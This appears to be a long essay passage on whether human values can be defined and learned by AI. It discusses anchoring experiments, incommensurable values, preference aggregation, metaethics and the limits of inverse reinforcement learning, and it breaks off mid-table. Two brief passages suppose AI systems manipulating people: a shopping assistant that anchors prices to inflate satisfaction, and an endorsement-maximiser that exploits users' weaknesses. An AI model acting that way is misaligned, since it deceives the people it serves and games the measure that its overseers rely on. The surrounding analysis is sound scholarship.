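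Students with social security numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product, than students with numbers below it, even though a social security number has no bearing on what the products are worth to anyone. The table gives the average maximum price in dollars for each fifth of the class.

| Students' numbers | Trackball | Keyboard | Ordinary wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
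|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 8.64 | 16.09 | 8.64 | 11.73 | 12.82 | 9.55 |
| Second fifth | 11.82 | 26.82 | 14.45 | 22.45 | 16.18 | 10.64 |
| Middle fifth | 13.45 | 29.27 | 12.55 | 18.09 | 15.82 | 12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | 21.18 | 34.55 | 15.45 | 24.55 | 19.27 | 13.27 |
| Highest fifth | 26.18 | 55.64 | 27.91 | 37.55 | 30.00 | 20.64 |

Each student's answers looked sensible on their own. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain how arbitrary prices can produce this orderly pattern. Suppose a student whose number ends in 25 knows only roughly what the wines are worth to her: $5 to $30 for the ordinary bottle and $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so her preferences don't settle whether to buy either bottle. She happens to say yes to the ordinary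 wine. Because she remembers that answer, she must also say yes to the rare wine and name a higher maximum price for it to be consistent.

Orderly behaviour need not come from preferences. The economist Gary Becker observed in 1962 that shoppers who chose at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a thing when its price rose. A shopper with $10 who spends a random share of it on chocolate spends $5 on average, which buys five bars at $1 each but only two and a half at $2. Plotting these purchases would produce a normal demand curve, even though the shopper has no preference about chocolate.

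A second experiment tested whether starting prices still influence people who know what they are valuing. The 132 participants, mostly MIT students, listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again if paid 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Everyone then stated, nine times, the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. Although they had all heard it, the average was about 60 cents in the group that had considered 50 cents, 40 cents in the group that had considered 10, and 44 cents in the group with no starting price. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report three studies in which some people had no prior sense even of whether an experience was good or bad, although they had tried it.

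These results are a problem for a value learner because its questions could produce the preferences it records. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws this conclusion and adds that an AI judged only by how well it satisfies stated preferences could succeed by changing what people want. For example, a shopping assistant that opened every conversation by mentioning a $90 keyboard might find that its customers were happy to pay $50, and would record that it was serving them well.

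### How far the anchoring results go

Later studies found much smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the manipulation and found that arbitrary numbers had only a very weak influence with ordinary market goods and none with simple lotteries. According to the Nottingham School of Economics, Fabio Tufano and his co-authors also found a smaller effect than the original study, and thought it premature to rebuild economics on the earlier result.

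Tufano and his co-authors argue that we should expect such disappointments when journals publish findings just because they are statistically significant. Suppose, for example, that researchers test 100 surprising ideas, of which 10 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the true effects and give a false alarm for 5% of the rest, they will announce, on average, 8 real effects and 4.5 that do not exist. More than a third of the announced findings would be false, even if no one cheated.

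The replication does not show that the original effect was one of these. Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, compared the two studies by dividing the difference between the groups by the spread of individual answers. The original effect was 0.94 and the replication's was 0.26, but the replication's margin of error extended to 0.64, still a sizeable effect. Nearly half of the payments people named in the replication were 10 cents or less, which left little room for precise measurement. Arbitrary numbers probably influence some prices, but it isn't safe to assume that they usually double or triple them.

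The original data also contain some evidence against the sceptic. Memory of earlier answers can explain why one student's prices are consistent, but not why students with different numbers rank the items similarly. In every fifth of the class, the keyboard had the highest average price and the design book came above the chocolates. This is only suggestive, because each group had about eleven students, and they may have been drawing on a shared idea of what such things cost in shops. Still, something that existed before the experiment shaped the order of their answers, even though the digits changed the amounts.

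Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe two extreme positions, that people already have preferences and that they construct them to fit the task in front of them. They say that most researchers hold a middle position, that consumers construct preferences when they are new to something. A wine merchant's ranking of wines could therefore be quite settled even if a student's is improvised. On this view, the stability of preferences varies from person to person, so there is no single answer to whether human preferences in general are stable.

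People construct preferences from their reasons and values, not out of nothing, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues. In the paper's model, a person first evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as beauty, health or honesty. The person then weighs these evaluations against each other, where possible, to form a preference, and finally decides what to do. The person need not go through every stage each time, because habits can preserve the results of earlier thinking.

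On this model, a sceptic can be right that a student had no price for the rare wine before anyone asked, even though the student had cared about good food and saving money for years. The price the student gave would then be useful evidence of those values, although random digits and other irrelevant influences may also have affected it. To separate the values from these influences, researchers could show people two of their own choices that conflict, let them revise either one, and repeat the exercise a month later. People who gave up the same choice for the same reason both times would presumably be drawing on something they already cared about. If the choice they gave up depended on the order of the questions, the sceptic's case would be stronger.

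### Values without a common scale

Even a person with lasting values may be unable to say which of two options is better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she is at serious risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may understand both lives well and still be unable to rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way. Dearnaley thinks shared intuitions similarly leave free and cohesive societies unranked.

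The structure of such a choice is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, while leaving scores 3 and 8. Let w be the weight she gives to freedom, between 0 and 1, and let security have the remaining weight. Then

staying is worth 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w,

leaving is worth 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w,

and staying is better only if w is more than 0.5. If her values establish no more than that w lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, they do not rank the two countries. A utility function has to choose a weight, and an AI that used one would give her a definite answer that she herself does not have.

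Her values still settle other questions. A third country that scores 3 for freedom and 6 for security has the same freedom as the second country and less security, so moving there is worse than moving to the second country at any weight below 1. This comparison doesn't require weights, so even someone who thinks it makes no sense to weigh freedom against security can accept that she should not move to the third country.

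A critic may suspect that she has an exact weight and that a year of thought might reveal it. But if she reached a decision after a year, she might have discovered what she cared about, or she might have made up her mind to become a certain kind of person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include such acts of will among the ways people's values change. If she decided by an act of will, there was no weight for an AI to predict at the start of the year. They suggest that a good assistant would help her understand both options and stay neutral about which is better. For everyday choices, such as weighing the quality of groceries against their cost, they think people can usually put their values on one scale, so an AI can too.

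The philosopher Ruth Chang also wants people to make the hard choices themselves. In her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she argues that human decisions in such cases are part of how values develop, and that an AI should be designed to call on a person when it faces one. She attributes the failures of current systems to mistaken assumptions about value, including the assumption that an AI can reliably achieve a goal such as fairness or merit by aiming at a measurable proxy.

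Her examples are real systems. Amazon wanted software to find the best job applicants and had it look for people who resembled its successful past hires. Most of those were men, and the software learned to mark down applications that mentioned, for instance, a women's chess club. American health-care companies wanted to find the sickest patients and treat them early, and used an algorithm that predicted how much each patient would cost. Black patients tended to receive less care than equally ill white patients, so they cost less. The algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have flagged.

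These cases show that two measures were bad, but not that every measure must fail across a wide range of circumstances. Chang proposes having machines process information about values directly, but it is unclear where that information would come from. If it comes from human judgements about who is the best candidate, those judgements are also measurable proxies for merit, though probably better ones than past hiring.

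Chang is not a sceptic about values themselves. She thinks that people have values to which their preferences can fail to respond, and that those values sometimes leave a choice open. She imagines a narcissist, Adam, who always puts himself first. If someone corrected his factual beliefs, fixed his logic and gave him a perfect imagination, he might still put himself first. Chang concludes that even his improved preferences need not reflect human values. A follower of Railton could answer that Adam's preferences might determine what is good for Adam without determining what is right. But the example still shows that Chang's view is far from the claim that there is nothing to get wrong.

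### Different kinds of values

A single number also hides the different kinds of reasons people have for a choice. Suppose three guests refuse a ham sandwich. One dislikes the taste, one is allergic to an ingredient, and one follows a religious law against eating pork. A utility function could give the sandwich the same low score for all three and correctly predict that they would refuse it.

It would do badly soon afterwards. A better recipe might persuade the first guest, and the second would happily eat ham made without the ingredient. The third would refuse both, and might be offended by an offer of money that the first would laugh at and accept. Knowing why the third guest refuses would also help an AI guess what she does on holy days, whereas it could guess very little about a person's other habits from a dislike of ham.

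Kinds of value also differ in ways that a learner could use. People seldom lie about whether they prefer an aisle seat, but they often exaggerate their political and religious devotion in public. Some food aversions form in childhood and last, while tastes in cooking keep developing into middle age. An AI that had learned when people change their minds about films would therefore have little basis for predicting when they change their religion, and testing its judgement about films would not show whether its judgement about sacred values could be trusted.

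A capable AI might work out these kinds for itself from enough records of human life, but people would still need to understand its categories well enough to check them. The variety is a problem for any definition that treats values as one sort of thing, including Dearnaley's definition of them as adaptations and Sotala's as concepts that carry feeling. It is less of a problem for the idea that values can be described, since each guest has a definite reason for refusing the ham.

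### Standards that people agree on

If values have no common scale even within one person, adding them up across people is harder still. The usual argument for adding them up is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI's, obey the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down for choices among gambles, and that everyone holds the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, the AI does too. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

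U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Neither the theorem nor people's choices determine what the weights should be. Suppose that Ben assigns a value of 3 to a new park and 1 to a car park, while Cara assigns 1 to the park and 2 to the car park. With equal weights, the park totals 4 and the car park 3. But multiplying all of Cara's numbers by ten would describe her choices among gambles just as well, and the car park would then total 21 and the park 13. Somebody has to decide how much Cara's preferences count against Ben's, because observing more of their choices will not settle it.

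Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that, instead of summing everyone's preferences, the people affected by each AI system should negotiate standards suited to its role, which the system should then meet. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others. Ben and Cara don't need to rank all possible outcomes the same way to agree that neither person's assistant may forge the other person's signature. Such rules are also easier for an AI to learn than everyone's preferences, and easier for the public to discuss.

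They argue that much current practice already works this way. When companies pay people to compare an AI's answers, the raters usually judge how helpful or harmless each answer is, not how much they like it themselves. The standard is set beforehand, and the ratings help the machine learn it, so counting every rater equally may be a mistake. For example, if most users would enjoy an AI that reproduced copyrighted stories, one might give the stories' writers a veto.

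LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise treats alignment as a matter of governance, which means asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it. Researchers rarely say for whom. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they scored did not identify the group whose values an AI was supposed to follow. Among those that did, the 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions acknowledged that its method mostly reflected the preferences of the developer's own labellers and researchers.

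Smart and colleagues think people form values in particular social settings, and they recommend learning from anthropology, which studies values as people live them. This is a reason to consult actual communities, but Smart and colleagues do not propose a procedure for reaching agreement between them. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes what happens to values inside institutions after people express them. A social media user may want meaningful connection, but the recommendation software records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Any agreement between communities would have to pass through the same process without losing its meaning.

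People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that each group can have its own system when that system hardly affects outsiders. Where a system could do serious harm, they hope even rivals will accept minimum safety standards. They also suggest that an AI could follow the rules people would agree to if they bargained, which would greatly reduce the need for actual bargaining.

That last suggestion still requires finding out what people value. To predict what Ben and Cara would agree to, an AI has to know what each of them wants and what each would give up for it. Real negotiations also depend on values, because people enter them wanting things. The agreement-based view is most convincing as an account of what an AI may do to people who disagree. It largely leaves open what would be good for any one of them, so Marta could negotiate excellent rules for her assistant and still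 not know whether to work less.

The view also needs its own account of error. If everyone in a valley agreed to let an AI drain the lake, and later regretted it, their agreement alone would not show that they had made a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require more than actual consent, and favour standards that can be justified to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. This gives a way to criticise an agreement that exploits a weak minority. But somebody must judge which rejections are reasonable, and children, animals and future generations cannot take part in the negotiation.

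### A useful vagueness

Some of this disagreement may come from the phrase "human values". The LessWrong post *Don't use the phrase "human values"* argues that the phrase confuses what people want with what is morally good, leaves unclear which humans it refers to, and often carries an unstated assumption that people would agree if they thought for long enough. It recommends specifying whose preferences one means, and whether these are their present preferences or the ones they would have after reflection.

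A reply, *the ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, defends the phrase "human values" partly on practical grounds. It argues that newcomers to AI alignment tend to start by arguing about which principles an AI should follow, much as a committee planning a nuclear power station may spend its time on the colour of the bicycle shed because everyone has an opinion about it. On this view, the central technical problem is how to point a mind at any target, and a vague term lets people work on that problem. It also argues that "values" is a placeholder for something in the human mind that differs from preferences, goals, morals and feelings, and that nobody yet knows how to describe properly. The post's author has tried to describe it and accepts that Byrnes has raised compelling arguments against the attempt.

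A placeholder can be useful, as the word "water" was before anyone had heard of H₂O. But people could easily check whether something was water, whereas claims about values, according to the reply, usually lack good feedback. The critic also objects that readers will not know the vagueness is deliberate, and the author largely agrees, preferring "alignment target" where it fits. The defence works for engineers who have not yet built a system they can direct at any goal, but not for Dearnaley's AI systems, which need the placeholder filled in.

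### What cross-cultural surveys can show

Any definition of *human* values, as opposed to one person's, also assumes that people share some values. Psychologists have proposed lists of shared values, and Smart and colleagues describe Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which a fixed set of basic values exists in every culture and stays fairly constant through a person's adult life. In this theory, people resolve conflicts between values by their order of importance. Smart and colleagues object that ethnographic studies show values to be more changeable and more dependent on circumstances.

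Researchers can test part of the sceptical view by asking people in many societies which acts they admire, or by searching written descriptions of those societies for signs of praise and blame. If people nearly everywhere praise courage and helping relatives, that is evidence against the view that each culture invents its values freely. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the societies were independent, because neighbours copy one another and many societies have common ancestors. Omissions from the written descriptions are also hard to interpret. An anthropologist who never mentions gratitude may have lived among people who did not value it, or may have been more interested in other subjects.

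Even a perfect survey of this sort would leave out how people rank the acts they praise. Everyone in two towns might admire both loyalty to family and fair dealing. But if an official had to fill a post and his nephew was the second-best candidate, people in one town might despise the official for passing over his nephew, while people in the other might despise him for giving his nephew the job. A survey of what people praise would show complete agreement between the towns, because it would record the same two values in both.

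To find the difference, researchers have to ask about the conflict itself, preferably in several versions, because the answer may change if the nephew is starving or the job is a surgeon's. Dearnaley's partial ordering requires shared rankings of this kind. A shared list of admired qualities would not be enough to construct that ordering or to determine what an AI should do in either town.

### What looks stable enough to describe

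The best candidates for a description are comparisons in which one option is better in some way the person cares about and worse in none. The woman choosing a country can rule out the third one even if she hasn't settled how much weight to give each consideration, and the business students ranked the better wine first whatever their digits were. Such comparisons would support some of the rankings Dearnaley relies on, including survival above extinction for people who see nothing good in extinction.

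The considerations people bring to a choice also seem more stable than the choices themselves. How much a person will pay for a bottle of wine may depend on a number she saw a minute ago, but her belief that cruelty counts against an act probably does not. This is a reasonable guess that the anchoring experiments did not test, though it fits the model in which people construct preferences from longer-lasting values. An AI could check it by asking people for their reasons on different days and in different settings.

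Exact amounts are much less promising, especially for things a person has never had to value before, and so are the rates at which people trade one serious value for another. An AI could still describe these honestly by recording a range and noting which circumstances move the answer within it. For the woman deciding whether to emigrate, it would record that she cares about freedom and security, that she gives freedom a weight between 0.4 and 0.7, and that she has not ranked the two countries. If the AI instead chose a weight of 0.55, it would be telling her to stay based on a number it had made up.

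## Whether a description of values can tell an AI what to aim at

An AI could know what the woman choosing between two countries cares about and still not know whether it should help her get it. Dearnaley's whole project has the same problem. If his AI systems finished the science, they could describe what everyone alive values and why, but the engineers want to know what the systems should pursue.

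### Hume's gap and Moore's question

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. The same argument can be applied to a scientific theory of values.

1. A conclusion about what anyone ought to do follows only from premises that include at least one claim about what someone ought to do.
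2. A scientific theory of values contains only claims about what people value and why.
3. So no conclusion about what an AI ought to do follows from such a theory alone.

If most people in a town value thrift, and an AI ought to help them live by their values, then it ought to help them save. Without the second premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, and interviewing more townspeople wouldn't change that. (Logic allows trivial exceptions. "It is raining" implies "Either it is raining or the AI ought to plant flowers", but this gives an AI that can see the rain no reason to plant anything.) Researchers who try to infer what people want from their behaviour face a formal version of this gap.

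G. E. Moore's open-question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), concerns the meaning of "good". Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "what humans evolved to prefer".

1. If the two expressions meant the same, "Humans evolved to prefer this, but is it good?" would be as pointless as "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
2. The question is not pointless. Someone who believes that the appetite for revenge is an adaptation can still wonder whether revenge is good.
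3. So the two expressions do not mean the same.

Moore's argument doesn't rule out that goodness is a natural property, because two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. Some philosophers hold that goodness is identical with a natural property in this way. Tucker (2017) defends Moore in *Simply Good*, but grants that Moore's moral programme is "increasingly unpopular". The argument still shows that no one can settle what is good by definition alone.

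### Dearnaley's reply

Dearnaley responds to Hume's is-ought problem in an aside in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. He says evolutionary moral psychology "ducks" the problem because it studies only factual questions about moral intuitions and, he suggests, treats the question of whether they are correct as out of scope. He still uses the word "should", so he distinguishes three things he might mean by it.

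| Sense of "should" | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | For evolutionary reasons, people tend to judge that one should | People should return favours |
| Evolutionary | Doing so tends to increase an individual's inclusive fitness | The immune system should fight infection |
| Engineering | Customers will be happier with this design | A kettle should boil quickly |

All three are claims of fact. Unless he specifies otherwise, Dearnaley means the descriptive one. When a commenter objects that human values can't be equated with the good or the right, he replies that he wants to set aside goodness as moral realists understand it, because they have failed for so long to agree on what it is. He is happy to talk about good design, assuming the customers are all of humanity.

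On this account, a definition of human values is part of a specification. Suppose customers want a kettle that boils a litre of water in two minutes. Heating a litre from 20°C to 100°C takes about 335,000 joules, so the element has to deliver

335,000 J ÷ 120 s ≈ 2,800 watts.

An engineer who says that a kettle's heating element "should" deliver 2,800 watts means only that the kettle will otherwise fail to meet its specification. The engineer doesn't have to solve any problem in moral philosophy to say this. In the same way, Dearnaley can say that an aligned AI "should" protect seashores if people like seashores and its specification is to serve what people like.

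The reply works against Hume and Moore, because Dearnaley doesn't derive an ought from an is and defines "human values" rather than "good". But the specification has to come from outside the science. Evolutionary psychology does not show that an AI should serve people's adaptations, just as the physics of heating water does not show that anyone should want it hot in two minutes.

### Choosing the specification

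Several descriptive theories offer a meaning for "human values", and they can all be true at once. People have inherited preferences, as Dearnaley holds, and concepts that carry feeling, as Sotala holds. There may also be facts about what they would want if fully informed, as Railton holds. Similarly, a botanist classes the tomato as a fruit, a cook classes it as a vegetable, and both are right. A customs officer who has to tax vegetables must choose between these classifications based on what the tax is for, because studying tomatoes more closely won't settle the choice.

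Dearnaley prefers his definition because it is clear, supports predictions and avoids the long disputes of moral philosophy. These are good reasons to study something, but they are not enough to make it an AI's goal. The record of everything people have ever bought is also clear and useful for prediction, but Dearnaley would not want an AI to take it as a goal.

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a LessWrong post of November 2025, John Wentworth argues that people who define a common word in their own way nearly always go on relying on its ordinary meaning. He suggests a useful test for this, which is to replace the word with an invented one such as "bixness". If we call the adaptations that govern which outcomes people prefer "bixes", then "An AI should promote human bixes" no longer sounds almost undeniable, as "An AI should promote human values" does, and a sensible listener would ask what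 was so good about bixes. Dearnaley's definition may still be the right one for an AI to use, but he has to argue for it without relying on the ordinary associations of "values".

A similar gap appears when Dearnaley gives practical advice. He writes that eating oneself into fatal diabetes is maladaptive "and thus also clearly a bad idea". The "thus" is persuasive because nearly every reader wants to stay alive. Contraception is maladaptive by the same measure, since it usually reduces the number of a person's descendants, but a couple who want no more children have no reason to consider it a bad idea. Dearnaley says his advice is prudential, and prudential advice depends on the goals of the person receiving it.

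The choice of customers is also more than a technical detail. Dearnaley argues for serving all of humanity by appealing to the human sense of fairness. But if a dictator commissions an AI that serves only him, then in the engineering sense it "should" obey him, since he is the customer. Dearnaley can correctly add that most people would judge this unfair, but that gives the dictator's engineers a reason to refuse only if they care about fairness or about what most people think.

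### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Dearnaley sets moral realism aside, but whether it is true affects how much his definition can achieve. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realism about value as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and judgements about what is good. On this view, cruelty could be bad even if everyone approved of it and would still approve after any amount of reflection.

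Street starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People in most times and places have thought they should repay help and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Hardly anyone thinks receiving help is a reason to harm the helper, and creatures with a tendency like that would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed or shared food with them.

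In her account, selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral judgements, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and these tendencies influenced the judgements people later learned to make. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, people would presumably judge killing infants differently.

Street's argument requires less of evolutionary psychology than Dearnaley's definition does. She needs only a broad evolutionary influence on the general pattern of people's values, so she doesn't have to match any particular value with an ancestral mechanism, which Smith argued researchers cannot do. She still calls the evolutionary claims speculative and makes her conclusions conditional on them.

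The realist then has to explain how this influence is related to the independent truths. If there is no relation, selection pushed people's judgements around without regard to truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. She lists six common judgements alongside their opposites. Suppose a coin toss had settled which member of each pair was true. The chance that selection favoured the true one every time would be

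(½)⁶ = 1/64,

and for thirty such pairs it would be less than one in a billion. The coin toss is only a rough picture, because evaluative truths may be connected, so that getting one right makes it likelier that people have others right too.

A realist might hope that centuries of reflection have corrected the errors in human values. Street agrees that reflection has changed those values a great deal. But people reflect by testing some of their evaluative judgements against others. If all the judgements they started with were unreliable, she argues, they would be using unreliable judgements to assess other unreliable judgements.

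The realist can claim instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. Street quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that humans may have evolved to respond to reasons just as cheetahs evolved to be fast. She treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and argues that it is worse than the simpler "adaptive link account", which doesn't require independent truths. On the simpler account, evaluative judgements were useful because they connected situations with helpful responses, much as a reflex connects a hot surface with pulling the hand away. For example, if a mother feels that she must protect her children, more of them will survive because she protects them, whether or not her feeling corresponds to an independent truth.

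Parfit's suggestion is more plausible for reasons to believe things than for reasons to value them. A hunter who saw fresh tracks and concluded that a lion was near lived longer because there really was a lion. Selection could have favoured a general ability to weigh reasons, and people could later have applied it to ethics, as they applied it to mathematics that did not help them survive. The realist then need not claim that selection favoured each true value separately. But the lion caused the tracks, and it is much less clear how the badness of cruelty, if it is independent of human attitudes, could produce any evidence for people to reason from. Parfit's suggestion keeps realism possible but does not explain how people came to know evaluative truths.

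For a scientific definition of values, the consequences vary:

| If realism is | Then a complete description of human values |
|---|---|
| True, and selection did not track value | Describes attitudes that may be mostly mistaken, and an AI that served them would act on the mistakes |
| True, and selection did track value | Is useful evidence about what is good, though people could still be wrong |
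| False | Covers the attitudes on which value depends, but leaves open which of them count |

The last case is the most favourable to Dearnaley, and Street recommends antirealism as the way out of the dilemma. But people can still be wrong about their reasons under antirealism. In one antirealist theory she describes, a person's reasons depend on what they would judge in reflective equilibrium, so they could be wrong about their reasons today. Dearnaley and the idealisers already disagree about whether to use present attitudes or reflective ones.

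A realist might hope that an AI could discover for itself what is good. *Dialogue*, a debate about whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, considers the thesis that leading language models have already moved beyond mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. But these models learned from human writing, so if Street is right about human judgements, they started from the same unreliable judgements. Their agreement with thoughtful people would then not show that either had found an independent truth.

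### Values and goodness

Wentworth argues in his post against defining goodness as human values, or human values as goodness. He thinks a person's values are roughly whatever produces a feeling of "yumminess" or yearning when they imagine it. His own values include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. Goodness, as people use the word, is whatever they tell one another to value. Children learn that it is good to share, tell the truth, obey their teachers and not pick their noses. Some of these rules help everyone get more of what they want, but he suspects that others mainly make children easier to manage.

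Wentworth gives the example of gay men in societies that condemn their attraction. The condemnation usually leaves the attraction in place and adds shame or loneliness. He therefore advises people to keep the parts of goodness they need for a satisfying life among others, and to let go of the rest. He warns against doing this carelessly, using the example of an imaginary man called Albert, who ignores every rule that gets in the way of a passing desire. Depending on his weakness, Albert ends up friendless, broke, ill or in prison.

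Commenters questioned whether yearning is a good measure of values. One endorses "help sick friends" as a value but mostly feels annoyed when he thinks about delivering the groceries. Byrnes, who thinks Wentworth's "values" are closer to desires, describes a twelve-year-old girl who longs to wear a crop-top with giant sweatpants because the older girls she admires do. She has made their norm her own and would be insulted to hear that she was only copying. Wentworth doesn't count her taste as one of her values if she is only anxious to fit in, but he does if the clothes themselves excite her, so people can come to hold values that others taught them.

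Another commenter imagined a sadist who gets great pleasure from torturing animals, although everyone taught him that it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, torture would seem to be among the man's values and the prohibition part of mere goodness. The commenter asked whether the man should then obey the prohibition only as far as doing so helps him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth replied that the man might have practical reasons to stop, such as keeping his friends. He added that if practically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should do so "according to their own values". He thinks people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the one universal good.

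His answer is consistent, but it makes "should" relative to a set of values. An AI that serves both the sadist and his horrified neighbour would have a different "should" for each of them and no rule for which to follow.

It is also hard to distinguish the sadist from the gay man using Wentworth's description alone. Each has a strong desire that persists despite his society's condemnation. Most people today would say that society is wrong about the gay man and right about the sadist. The obvious difference is that the animals suffer. Biology can establish that they do, but counting their suffering against the sadist's pleasure requires a normative premise. Wentworth's follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), claims that people can keep the good parts of goodness without most of the rest, and a reader asked how to identify the good parts. If everyone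 chooses by their own yearnings, the sadist and his neighbour will keep different parts.

In his reply, *In Defense of Goodness* (2025), Abram Demski agrees that goodness differs from anyone's personal values but objects to discarding it. He points out that one person's values are already a compromise, since the brain probably contains several learning systems with different rewards. He argues that goodness is a similar compromise among many people. Saying "I like this park" describes the speaker, whereas saying "This park is good" invites anyone who dislikes it to object. A group that acts together needs a word for what it is trying to achieve.

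This handles the sadist better, because the neighbour objects, most of the group sides with her, and so torture does not count as good. Demski also includes care for animals and for beings that might join the group later, so goodness isn't just an average of human wishes.

Wentworth objects that what people say about goodness doesn't come from fair bargaining. Claims spread because they are catchy or provoke outrage, sometimes harming everyone involved. The researcher Wei Dai points out that bargaining power can change for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. Suppose Dan wants an opera house and Eve wants a hospital, and they agree to divide a fund between the projects according to their wealth. While they are equally rich, each project gets half. If a rise in share prices then doubles Dan's wealth, the opera house gets two-thirds. If goodness is whatever the bargain produces, Dan's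 luck on the stock market has made the opera house better.

Demski can answer that only a fair bargain counts. He already says that groups in conflict should try to bargain, and he marks this "should" as normative. These additions make his proposal more attractive as a goal for an AI, but it is then no longer purely a description of how people use "good", so observation alone cannot confirm it.

A later post, *Legitimate Deliberation*, makes the same argument about reasoning. Under its definition, Alice endorses Bob's opinion about rain if she expects that she would adopt it on learning it. This only describes how Alice expects to react, and an AI that tried to maximise such endorsement might exploit her weaknesses. The post therefore proposes aiming at legitimacy, the standard that endorsement ought to follow, and rules out feedback that an AI obtains by manipulating people. A contract that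 someone signed while drunk fails a similar test in law.

### The premise a description needs

A description can still change what people think they ought to do. For example, Greene (2010), in *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, describes his experiments about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. When the only way to save them was to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, about 30% of people approved. In a different group, about 60% approved of dropping the man through a trapdoor. People seem to respond to whether the killer uses direct physical force, often without realising it.

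Greene points out that if someone phoned from the footbridge for advice, nobody would answer that it depended on whether they planned to use their hands. Anyone who accepts that the method doesn't matter now has a reason to revise one of the two verdicts. The experiment showed that the method influences people's judgements, but the premise that it shouldn't came from elsewhere. Even together, the finding and the premise don't show whether to approve of both killings or condemn both.

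Without a normative premise, a scientific account of values can predict what people will welcome, resent or regret. It can also identify which appetites make a long life less likely for someone who wants one, and which outcomes two rivals would both accept. Much of a good adviser's work is of this kind, because the person asking for advice supplies the goal.

For an AI that acts on its own initiative, someone has to supply the goal in advance. Dearnaley's AI systems already want to serve people well, so nobody has to prove to them that they ought to. They lack only a statement of what serving people consists in, and the least premise that would complete the argument is:

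*To serve people well is to promote what they value in the sense given by theory T.*

If theory T then shows that people value seashores, the systems have a reason to protect seashores. Engineers can adopt this premise without believing in moral realism, simply as a decision about what to build. The premise is still normative, because no experiment could show which theory belongs in place of T. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* compares such choices to inventing one's own encryption, and warns against making highly consequential systems depend on an idea that hasn't been extensively reviewed. Engineers who adopt the premise would therefore be wise to keep it open to correction.

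The premise also has consequences its supporters may not want. If T equates values with what people yearn for, a sadist's pleasure counts in favour of torture, and only other people's objections count against it. If everybody shared his tastes, nothing would count against it. Engineers who reject that result have to add that an animal's suffering matters whether or not any human objects to it.

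## Whether observation can separate values from mistakes

If the engineers adopt a premise of this kind and tell their AI to serve what people want, the AI still has to work out which of people's actions reflect what they want and which are mistakes. The three-year-olds who pointed at five candies and received two show how misleading a single choice can be. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that however many choices the AI observes, in however many situations, it cannot separate the two unless it also starts with assumptions it cannot get from watching people.

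Their result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and a method based on this assumption will infer a preference from a repeated mistake.

### Four explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann use three terms. A person's policy, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. ("Reward" here means what the person values, and not a signal in the brain.) The planner, p, turns R into π, biases included. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if

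p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π, and can predict everything the person will do, which makes the observer's task as easy as possible. Even so, they prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π is compatible with every reward function. This planner is a ridiculous account of a human being, but it predicts everything the person does, so no observation can count against it.

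More realistic planners raise the same problem. For example, a man might eat at the same restaurant every evening. The waiter brings a slice of cake and a salad to his table, and the man always takes the cake. At least four explanations fit his behavior.

| Account | Value of cake | Value of salad | How he chooses | What an AI serving these values would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
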